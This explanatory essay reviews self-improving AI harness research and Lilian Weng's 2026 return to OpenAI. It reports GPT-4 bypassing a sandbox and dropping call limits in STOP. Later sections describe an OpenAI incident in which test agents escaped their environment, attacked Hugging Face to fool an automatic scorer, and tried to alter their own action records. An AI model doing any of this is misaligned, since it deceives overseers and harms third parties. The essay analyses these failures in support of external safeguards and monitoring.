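c*(s) = argmax over c of J_train(c; s)

s* = argmax over s of J_val(c*(s))

J is the score on a set of tasks. The inner search finds the context that scores highest on the training tasks under a given method. The outer search finds the method whose best context scores highest on a separate set of tasks. ACE always produces a list of lessons, but MCE could produce a search tool or a small code library if that works better.

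### A program that improves its own improver

STOP is the oldest of the self-improving harnesses Weng discusses, and the simplest to write down. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, define an improver I as a program that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution, ideally with a higher score:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The researchers wrote the first improver themselves. It asks the language model for several better versions of the solution and returns whichever scores highest. To measure how good an improver is, they average its results over a set of tasks D:

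û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over the tasks in D, each with its own scoring function and starting solution. An improver whose final solutions score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three tasks averages 0.7.

An improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so it can work on itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here the solution is the improver's own code, and the scoring function is û. The current improver prompts the model for better versions of that code, tests each one on the tasks and returns the best, which becomes the improver for the next round.

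In the main experiment, a program had to predict the labels of ten-bit strings after seeing labelled examples. Each label depended on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the first improver averaged 61% on problems it had not seen, and the average rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other kinds of problem. It beat the original on all of them, but the margins varied widely: it scored 75.1% against 21.2% on 3SAT, a well-known type of logic puzzle, and 22.1% against 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

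The average fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, but only 12% of its 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Its ideas were usually reasonable, but its code was often wrong or too simple. In one kind of failure, the new improver changed random bits of text in the code it was working on. This did little harm to a short solution but could ruin the much longer improver. Mixtral declined more slowly because most of its changes, such as better documentation, did almost nothing. Weng concludes that a recursive structure is not enough and the model must also be capable enough to improve the mechanism.

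The method also has a weakness, because û measures how well an improver works on other tasks, which is only indirect evidence of how well it can improve itself. If one round damages the improver, the damaged version runs the next round.

### Self-Harness

A more recent system has a stricter test for each change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, used the same model to do the tasks and to edit its own harness. The model's weights and the tests stay fixed. Each round works as follows:

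1. The agent attempts a set of "held-in" tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. It looks at why the test failed, what the agent did, and whether that behaviour led to the failure. Two attempts might both run out of time, one because the agent kept repeating a broken command and the other because it was waiting for a huge download. They need different fixes.
2. The model sees these groups, along with behaviour it should preserve and edits it has already tried. It proposes several different edits, each small and aimed at one cause of failure.
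3. The system tests each edit on the held-in tasks and on "held-out" tasks, whose records the model never sees. It merges the edits that pass into the harness and starts again.

To decide whether an edit passes, the system counts successful attempts before and after:

Δ_in = P_in(new) − P_in(old)

Δ_out = P_out(new) − P_out(old)

It accepts the edit if neither difference is negative and at least one is positive. Suppose the old harness passes 40 held-in attempts and 18 held-out attempts, and the model proposes these two invented edits:

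| Edit | Held-in passes | Held-out passes | Δ_in | Δ_out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the output file early | 43 | 18 | +3 | 0 | Accept |
| Abandon any command that fails once | 48 | 17 | +8 | −1 | Reject |

The rejected edit adds seven passes overall, compared with three for the accepted one. But the loss on the held-out tasks could mean that abandoning commands helps mainly on the tasks the model has studied. The loss could also be bad luck, since an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each test twice to reduce this problem.

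They tested three open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (jobs that involve several apps). The table shows pass rates on the held-out tasks before and after.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
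| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The Terminal-Bench figures come from 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each, so MiniMax went from 17 passes to 26 out of 42. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is a single extra pass. The held-out tasks also helped decide which edits survived, because the rule rejects any edit that lowers the held-out score. This favours edits that get lucky on those tasks. A third set of tasks, kept back until the end, would have given a cleaner estimate. But luck can't plausibly explain GLM-5's jump on AppWorld, which had 90 held-out tasks.

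Most of the surviving edits encouraged good working habits, and they differed between models. MiniMax's new harness included instructions to create the required output early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen's had a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. Before that edit, Qwen had failed one task when it struggled to edit a script it needed, deleted the script and stopped. GLM-5's added an instruction to make sure tools it had installed still worked in the next command-line session.

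Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a basic harness, with a short prompt and simple tools for files and commands. Engineers may have already built many of these habits into commercial harnesses, which would leave less for the loop to improve there.

### Searching through whole programs

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether AI can improve on good human work. In it, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed harnesses for other models. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses, and Claude Code could search a folder with the code, scores and complete records of every one it had tried. This is Weng's pattern of using files as memory, on a large scale. In the most demanding setting, Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round.

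The complete records made a big difference. On a text classification test, the median harness scored 34.6% when Claude Code saw only the code and scores of earlier attempts, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full records. The summaries apparently left out details it needed to work out why a harness had failed.

In the final test on three sets of texts, the best harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the strongest hand-designed alternative. It also gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text to read. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where it scored 45% against ACE's 29%. It did slightly worse than ACE on chemistry. On nine datasets not used in the search, it led by an average of 2.9 points.

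On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues started from two strong harnesses, and the improvement was much smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the new harness and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, one of the two starting harnesses. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% with the new harness, against 35.5% for the next-best agent. The search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. The researchers checked the code for answers to specific tasks, but a harness can be tailored to a test in less obvious ways. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a similar project, reported a larger gain on the benchmark, from 69.7 to 77.0.

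The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) comes closer to Yudkowsky's loop because its agents edit their own code. Its name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an AI changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with coding tests. Jeff Clune was one of the senior authors.

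The DGM starts with one coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own tests, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Weng writes that new agents need high scores to join, but in the paper weak ones can join too. This is a form of evolutionary search, and keeping weak agents gives it variety. The best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

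After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The DGM's changes included more precise file editing and making several attempts at a problem, then using a model to select the best one. Part of the gain therefore presumably comes from using more computation on each task. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%.

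In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not help make further improvements. That version progressed at first, but its gains soon tapered off and it ended up behind the full DGM. This is some of the best evidence in the essay that a harness loop can build on its own improvements. But the DGM was slow, with a single run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks, and it could not change the rules for choosing agents or maintaining the archive.

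Weng thinks evolutionary search suits problems where a computer can quickly score an answer, such as making a kernel faster. She also warns that these searches can fill up with variants of the same solution. ShinkaEvolve, a newer system in her review, addresses this by rejecting programs too similar to ones it already has.

### Does a better model write a better harness?

The DGM's designers assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by separating the model that updates a harness from the model that uses it. They tried different pairings of seven models on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (using outside tools) and SkillsBench (tasks from many fields, with written instructions the agent can load).

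The choice of model to write the updates made surprisingly little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. On one data-processing task, an Opus agent repeatedly failed to filter out certain events. Both Qwen and Opus wrote instructions that fixed the problem, with the same steps in the same order.

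Much better models made improvements of about the same size as weaker models. If this holds generally, it counts against the idea that a harness loop would speed up.

The model that *used* the harness mattered more. This table shows each model's pass rate with the original harness and with updates from whichever of three updaters helped it most.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
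|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

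Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most. On SkillsBench, the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, loaded instructions in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load them, it followed them 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, and much less often as a task went on.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had little left to gain. This explanation is plausible on SWE-bench Verified, but not on SkillsBench, where Opus failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks yet gained only 5.8 points. The pattern is also less clear outside SWE-bench Verified, and taking the best of three updaters makes every gain look slightly larger.

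*HarnessOpt-Bench* (August 2026) supports the opposite conclusion about which models should write the updates. It gives a model control of the whole search, including what to test and which changes to keep, and finds that newer models generally do better. Seven of the ten pairs of models it compared differed clearly. Lin and colleagues gave every updater the same fixed procedure, and on two of the three benchmarks the updater could change only the written instructions. Perhaps a small model can write down the lesson from a failed attempt as well as a large one, but running a long search takes more ability. That would also fit the results from STOP, where GPT-3.5 had good ideas but could not turn them into working code.

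A better harness also did not make up for a weaker model. Even when Lin and colleagues gave the weakest of three agents its best updater and the strongest agent its worst, the strongest led by at least 18.6 points on every benchmark. Weng likewise writes that "intelligence is still the core".

### Changing the weights as well

If the model matters that much, changing only the harness may miss the biggest gains. *SIA* tests a system in which a separate agent reads the records of each attempt and decides whether to edit the harness or train the model with RL. On a test of Chinese criminal charges, harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% and then stopped helping. Training the model raised it to 70.1%.

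Weng calls the evidence provisional. The agent making the decisions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than the GPT-OSS-120B that did the task, so this was not really a model improving itself. She also finds the baselines too weak for a clean comparison with other methods. *SIA* describes running the programs the model wrote during training on the test cases themselves, which would make the 70.1% an overestimate of its accuracy on new cases. The harness result is a little odd because the edits ended up building a conventional text classifier, of a type that existed long before language models.

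Other systems alternate between the two kinds of change. *Co-Harness* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a better harness produces cleaner examples of successful work, which make better training data. The stronger model then avoids its old mistakes and exposes new weaknesses in the harness, which the system can fix in the next round. Joint training can also reduce the need for a strong outside helper. Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its harness as well as solve tasks. On Meta-Harness's text classification test, it did about as well as the 120-billion-parameter model with a harness designed by Claude Code.

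But training the model doesn't always help. *CoTrace* (2026), which studied what data to use when a harness and model improve together, found that training helped in only one of its two cases. Harness changes can also produce large gains without training. *Evo²* (2026) changes both the harness and the model, but its harness method alone raised a GPT-5-mini agent's score from 24.4% to 48.3%.

Weng's prediction about where self-improvement starts looks fairly good. Harness loops already work, at modest cost, on models whose weights only the developer can access. There is much weaker evidence that they keep working as the harness improves. Meta-Harness gained only a little on Terminal-Bench 2 from a strong starting point, which suggests that progress may soon depend on better models. Weng's forecast allows for that, since she expects harnesses to lead to automated research on the models themselves.

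### Research is harder to score

Weng sees the most unsolved problems in that second stage. The loops in her essay work best with a fast, objective score, but nobody has such a score for whether a research question is worth asking. She praises the AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from an idea to a written paper, for showing how much a harness can coordinate. But a plausible paper can still contain invented citations or weak experiments.

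She cites a January 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, who gave AI agents only basic tools and asked them to turn ideas into papers. Human experts picked four ideas for the full process, and one became a finished paper. When the programming got difficult, the agents tended to drift from the proposed method to a simpler, more familiar one. They also declared success when the results were mostly noise. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but a harness that rewards finished papers would still reward both habits.

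Weng suspects training data makes this worse. Researchers publish their successes much more often than their failures, so a model may learn little about when to give up on an idea. She wants harnesses to record failed attempts, which would also stop agents from repeating them.

Some effects of an agent's work appear too late for a test to catch. An agent can finish a programming task today and leave code that hundreds of engineers will struggle to maintain for years. The usual reinforcement learning is based on whether the tests pass, so it doesn't account for the later maintenance problems.

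### What has to stay outside the loop

Self-Harness worries Weng because it resembles letting a program edit its own operating system. She writes that people need to choose carefully which parts the AI can edit, and that "permission control and security layers need to live outside this loop". She later says the evaluator, which scores the changes, also needs to be outside the loop. She also recommends held-out tests, audits of the agent's records and human review of important decisions.

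STOP had already shown why. Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on the number of model calls into the text of an early improver, and GPT-4 often dropped them from new versions as a "simplification". Without enforcement, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected those programs. The improver's code also had a setting that made programs run in a sandbox. In 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve that code, GPT-4 produced a version that bypassed the sandbox, usually with a comment about efficiency. A warning not to change the setting made no significant difference.

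The scoring also had a flaw. When one version returned its predictions in an unexpected format, the program calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. This can happen if the code compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 of each, that makes 10,000 comparisons, and if half match by chance, dividing by 100 gives an "accuracy" of 5,000%. The loop keeps whatever scores highest, so it can select a version that benefits from such an error without anyone intending to cheat. Weng had described this problem in her 2024 essay on reward hacking.

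The newer systems follow at least part of her advice. Self-Harness keeps its tests fixed and lets the model edit only certain parts of the harness. Zhang and colleagues say riskier changes would need a stricter check than the pass rate. The DGM runs its agents in sandboxes with time limits and keeps a history of every change. Lin and colleagues logged each update and barred the updaters from touching the evaluation scripts, but cautioned that this would not guarantee safety in real use. An unsafe shortcut written into a harness could spread much further than one bad answer, because a harness rule affects every later task.

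Auditing an agent's traces, the records of what it did, works only if the agent can't alter them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a November overview of the field, cites the paper *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*. The traces would therefore need the same protection as the permissions and the evaluator.

Weng wants people to "move up the stack, not be removed from the loop", meaning they should spend less time on routine steps and intervene at the points where their judgement matters. She doesn't say how to find those points, and she leaves open how much of the oversight could be handed to AI.

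## Late July 2026: the resignation, the return and how they were read

Weng made her resignation public on Monday 27 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed on Wednesday 29 July that she was coming back. Huxiu gives 27 July for the resignation, but 凤凰网 reports that she published her resignation letter on Tuesday 28 July, and The Next Web also says Tuesday.

Weng posted the letter on X at noon on Monday, San Francisco time, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number. It was then 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing, which probably explains the date 凤凰网 gave. The Next Web may have confused the date of the letter with her last day at Thinking Machines Lab, which was Tuesday.

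On Wednesday The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed it to TechCrunch and Business Insider. CFi.CN's *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, described OpenAI's statement by 3:11 that afternoon, San Francisco time, so at most about 51 hours passed between the letter and the confirmation. Chinese headlines gave the gap as 24 or 48 hours, apparently depending on whether they counted from her last day or from the letter.

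She and OpenAI had probably been talking for longer than that. Companies rarely take only two days to hire someone to lead a team, and when OpenAI hired three people from the same lab in January, it said the hiring had been under way for several weeks. But neither side has said when the talks began.

### The letter

Weng told her colleagues that in the previous seven months she had been ill more often and more seriously than at any other time in her life. She did not name an illness. In passages that The Next Web quotes from Business Insider, she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had spent several months thinking about leaving before accepting that she could not keep up a startup's pace.

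The seven months before the letter, starting in late December, included the departures of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz and the work on Inkling. Weng had tried to take proper sick leave while the whole company was rushing to release the model, but guilt made it hard for her to rest.

She had also considered staying in a smaller role with less stress and uncertainty. According to Huxiu, she decided it would not suit her because she feels she is doing a bad job whenever she can't put everything into the work she is responsible for.

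Weng wanted to stay in AI, writing that she still loved the field and enjoyed reading new research papers. She wanted her next job to be "more predictable" and "scoped", and she did not want to be a cofounder again. But in another post on X, she wrote that the fun part of being a cofounder was how it "forced" her to develop new perspectives on company strategy and team building.

The letter ends with "The future worth building is human," which is also the title of Thinking Machines' statement of its mission "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". Huxiu reads the line as a comment on Weng's health. It was also a friendly farewell to the people she was leaving, and there is little reason to read a view about AI policy into it.

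Murati replied warmly in public, thanking Weng for everything she had done for the company. "We'll miss you," she wrote, and "I'm glad that you're putting your health first." Murati had reportedly been much harsher about Zoph in January.

The departure still hurt the lab. By May, 13 of its 42 founding members had left, according to The Next Web. Weng was at least the fourteenth, so a third of the founding team had left within 18 months of the lab's launch.

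### What OpenAI said about the job

OpenAI's description of the job was short, and reports of it differ in emphasis. CFi.CN reports that Weng will lead a high-level team focused on speeding up the company's internal research, particularly on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Huxiu describes a high-level team that supports research across OpenAI, including RSI. 凤凰网, citing a spokesperson's statement to Business Insider, says the team focuses on RSI. Ramesh (2026) says the same in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* and adds that OpenAI created the role for this purpose.

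The broader description is probably closer to what OpenAI said, since a short news report could easily reduce it to RSI, the most newsworthy part. If so, the team might spend much of its time on fairly ordinary work, such as making coding agents more reliable for OpenAI's researchers.

The difference may not matter much in practice. A team that uses AI to speed up OpenAI's research is working on RSI by OpenAI's loose definition, even if people make all the important decisions, though it would not count under Anthropic's stricter one.

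Eight weeks before Weng's return, OpenAI said in its June proposal for US regulation that RSI might be the most important safety issue in advanced AI over the coming decade. But the reported descriptions of her job are about making research faster, and none includes a safety task for the team.

OpenAI did not disclose the team's size, whom Weng would report to or whether the team belonged to its safety organisation. Knowing where the team sits in the company would be less informative than it once was, because OpenAI's safety and research teams now share a single leader. Huxiu also points out that nothing is public about Weng's working hours or any arrangements for her health.

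### Was it a contradiction?

The Next Web found the move ironic: "Weng wanted a slower lane. She got the fastest problem in the field." According to Huxiu, TechCrunch also saw an apparent contradiction but said that a defined research job at an established company might involve less of the direct pressure of a startup.

Huxiu makes the best case that there was no contradiction. A cofounder has to worry about hiring, fundraising, strategy, company culture and investors' expectations, as well as the research and the products. Weng gave up that set of duties. She had said in the letter that she wanted to stay in AI but not as a cofounder, and the OpenAI job meets both conditions.

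Ramesh writes as though the OpenAI job will be good for Weng's health, saying that it has clearer boundaries and lets her work at the forefront of AI without giving up what she needs to recover. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed supports that. The letter also gives a reason for doubt, since Weng turned down a smaller role at Thinking Machines because she could not bear to do a job with less than full effort, and she could take the same attitude to OpenAI.

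Still, because Weng had cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, any trouble raising money or loss of another researcher would have been her problem even in a smaller role there. She doesn't have the same responsibility for OpenAI's finances, which may make it easier for her to concentrate on one job.

OpenAI can be a hard place to work while ill. In April, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo was taking several weeks of medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Simo wrote that she had "postponed medical tests and new therapies" throughout her time at OpenAI to stay focused on the job. By late July she had left her full-time position to become a part-time adviser. Simo had been responsible for much more of the company than Weng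 is likely to be, so her experience is only a rough guide to Weng's.

Before news of Weng's return, Business Insider had written about her as one of several AI leaders whose health had suffered. iFeng's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, also mentions Simo and Greg Yang, a cofounder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Yang became an informal adviser after a diagnosis of Lyme disease and said he sometimes slept 12 hours a day without recovering his energy. Weng's case looks rather different, because Simo and Yang both moved to much lighter roles while she went to another leadership job.

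The irony The Next Web saw depends partly on assuming that a more important problem makes for a harder job. Some AI teams in Silicon Valley do work 72 hours a week, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on six days. But a researcher's hours need not depend on the problem's importance, and someone could work reasonable hours on recursive self-improvement. Weng had also spent nearly seven years at OpenAI and presumably knew what she was agreeing to.

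### A safety leader working on speed

CFi.CN reported in its headline that OpenAI was rehiring an AI safety expert to accelerate research on recursive self-improvement. That could alarm someone who worries about such research, because the person who built OpenAI's Safety Systems team would now be helping to speed up the kind of development she might once have been expected to restrain.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives this worry some support. It treats AI that greatly speeds up the company's research as a danger and requires a halt to development at the Critical threshold. If Weng's team succeeds, it will move OpenAI closer to that threshold.

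On a more hopeful reading, OpenAI has put someone with safety experience where the risk is greatest. Weng had thought a lot about reward hacking, which could do serious damage in automated research because an agent that fakes a good result might lead OpenAI to train its next model in the wrong way. A team leader without her background might build the same research tools but leave the AI able to change its permissions and the evaluator.

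That argument is strongest if OpenAI would have built the tools anyway. It almost certainly would have, since it had made an automated researcher its main goal months before Weng came back. But a capable leader could also help the company build them sooner, leaving less time to develop safeguards. Her return would therefore help safety only if she improved the safeguards enough to make up for any time lost.

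Describing her only as a safety leader is also a bit misleading. She began at OpenAI in robotics, and her interests had broadened again by the time she returned. Her 2025 essay *Why We Think*, which Huxiu mentions, covers how models use extra computation to reason, how reinforcement learning affects this and how models correct themselves. These topics are largely about capability, though they also matter for safety. If she did move from safety towards capabilities, the move began before OpenAI rehired her.

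凤凰网 goes further and treats the July essay as the reason OpenAI gave her the job. It imagines her building a production line that could produce new GPT models automatically. The essay clearly fits the job, but that doesn't show it got her hired. The production line also goes well beyond the reported job description and the essay, in which Weng wanted people to keep making the important decisions.

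Huxiu's *翁荔回归OpenAI，英伟达押注Ilya，AI 大牛要用“AI 造AI* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's confirmation, discusses Weng's move alongside Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia planned to increase the startup's computing power about tenfold, yet Sutskever had also signed a statement, along with more than 1,100 others who work in AI, calling for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. According to the article, most people in the industry now accept that such research has begun and disagree mainly about which decisions humans must keep.

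Based on the public evidence, Weng's job is to advance AI capabilities, and she is unusually well prepared to notice the dangers of that work. Her authority matters more than her background, however. The hopeful reading would be much stronger if her team controlled what research agents were allowed to change and could stop a project that looked unsafe. OpenAI has not said whether her team has either power.

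### Money, computing power and influence

Axios used Weng's move to illustrate how often top AI researchers change employers. Some receive enormous offers, while others want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. Researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. An executive recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world".

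Money is a less obvious explanation for Weng than for most employees, because she was leaving a company she had cofounded. Founders often earn their shares over four years. If Weng had such an agreement from February 2025, when Murati announced the lab, she would have earned about 35% of her shares after 17 months and lost the rest by leaving. The lost shares could have been worth a lot, since the lab's valuation was rising. OpenAI could have offered enough to make up for them, but neither her shares in the lab nor her pay at OpenAI is public.

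Another Axios article argues that AI founders have less reason to stay than founders used to. Many can sell some of their shares early, and almost every AI startup they might join looks valuable. In October 2025 Axios had suggested that investors demand stricter terms to keep founders, but founders gained more chances to sell. Stricter terms would have made it more expensive for Weng to leave, but would not have helped with the illness she gave as her reason.

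Axios also suggests that AI companies are relatively easy to start, so their founders have not put in the "blood and toil" that would make them stay. This explanation doesn't fit Weng well, as she said the work had made her ill. Axios's observation that many AI founders are "researchers at heart" fits her better, because she went back to a research job even though she had enjoyed some of the company-building.

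Computing power could explain why she chose OpenAI. Testing a better way to train a leading model takes a huge number of chips, and Thinking Machines Lab would not start installing its big order of Nvidia systems until 2027. OpenAI already trained some of the strongest models and had hundreds of researchers who could use whatever her team built, which made it an obvious place to study how AI speeds up AI research.

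Whether the move increased her influence is harder to judge. As one of six founders, she had a say in the whole direction of Thinking Machines Lab, while at OpenAI she leads one team in a much bigger company. But that team works on OpenAI's main research goal, and its results could affect far more people, so she may have more influence over AI as a whole even if she has less within her company.

Another incentive applies to researchers generally. Some told Axios they feared that AI would take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining power, so they wanted to use that power while they had it. Weng's new team is meant to hasten some of that automation. A researcher who expected the team to succeed would have a good reason to accept a strong offer now, but there is no evidence that this influenced Weng.

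The health explanation is compatible with each of these. Illness can explain why she left Thinking Machines Lab, while computing power and the work itself can explain why she chose OpenAI over a quieter job elsewhere. The letter gives details only about why she left.

OpenAI still had trouble keeping people after Weng returned. It hired Noam Shazeer, a prominent language-model researcher, from Google that summer, but less than four weeks after it confirmed Weng's return, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz had joined Meta. OpenAI had announced Metz's return from Thinking Machines Lab only seven months earlier.

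## July and August 2026: a security incident and a pause in training

When OpenAI confirmed Weng's return on 29 July, it had already slowed the research she was coming back to accelerate. Earlier that month, agents in an internal cybersecurity test had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and had broken into part of OpenAI's own research systems.

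An unreleased research model led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Both ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure the limits of their abilities. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that on 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

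METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 agents in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their test. The automatic scorer did not check how they got the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected it to, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool it.

This was reward hacking, the subject of Weng's 2024 essay, and hundreds of agents were doing it at once. Some also tried to alter the records of their actions, mostly without success. A week before the attack peaked, Weng had written that an AI should not be able to edit the evaluator or the permission controls.

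OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent had to recreate a program, found a way to copy the original and got a positive reward for it.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read a model's chain of thought were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors work, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve them.

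In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's normal harness and system message could also make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But researchers often need to run models without those protections, particularly when testing what a model can do.

### What stopped and what continued

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are a kind of sandbox, and in RL each attempt at a programming task needs one. Without them, much agent training has to stop.

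OpenAI soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which work could resume. Computing power for RL fell sharply while teams adapted.

The company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It hasn't given exact dates, but its figures suggest that the pause fell between 20 July and 6 August, so Weng's return probably became public in the middle of it. Astra, the next major model, did not stop entirely, but most of the computing power for its RL experiments in that period went to tests of the new safety and security measures.

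On 7 August OpenAI added limits that applied only to Astra. The model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra could now run only in research environments with stronger security, and OpenAI had to monitor it whenever it used tools. Some training and testing already met the new standard. On 18 August, teams still had to move a significant number of other workloads, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

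*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout this period. The pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Its largest planned RL run, for a later model, was still on hold on 26 August. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that the reason was "various degrees of misalignment".

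OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after imposing the extra limits. It was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The episode is probably the best guide to what OpenAI would do if a model reached Critical for self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at that level, but in Astra's case some development continued in the more secure environments.

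The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the slowdown was substantial and gave OpenAI credit for it, though he said outsiders could not verify its effect. He also quoted Joshua Saxe's less flattering explanation that no company wants to train models that keep hacking their containers and exposing it to lawsuits. Safety concerns and self-interest could both have played a part. But if self-interest was the main motive, OpenAI might be slower to pause over a danger that did not hurt the company in the short term.

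### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the August limits, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI didn't publish the amounts, but the percentages show how large the two groups were relative to each other. Let A be Astra's allocation before the limits and O the allocation for all other models. The other models gained 0.172 × O, and this was 85% of what Astra lost:

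0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

O = 0.5032 × A / 0.172 ≈ 2.93 × A

The other models therefore already had nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, which is why a fairly small percentage rise could absorb most of a large percentage fall. If Astra started with 100 units, the change looks like this:

| Models | Before the limits | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100.0 | 40.8 | −59.2 |
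| All others | 292.6 | 342.9 | +50.3 |
| Total | 392.6 | 383.7 | −8.9 |

The total fell by 8.9 units out of 392.6, or about 2.3%. OpenAI's 85% figure is approximate, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The total would have fallen by 3.2% at 80% and by 1.4% at 90%.

A lab can pause one model and still do almost as much research as before. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, and OpenAI researchers reportedly found other uses for the ones they could no longer use for Astra. Some of that work may later help the paused model, for example if a team tests a better training method on a smaller model and can use it on the larger one when the restrictions end.

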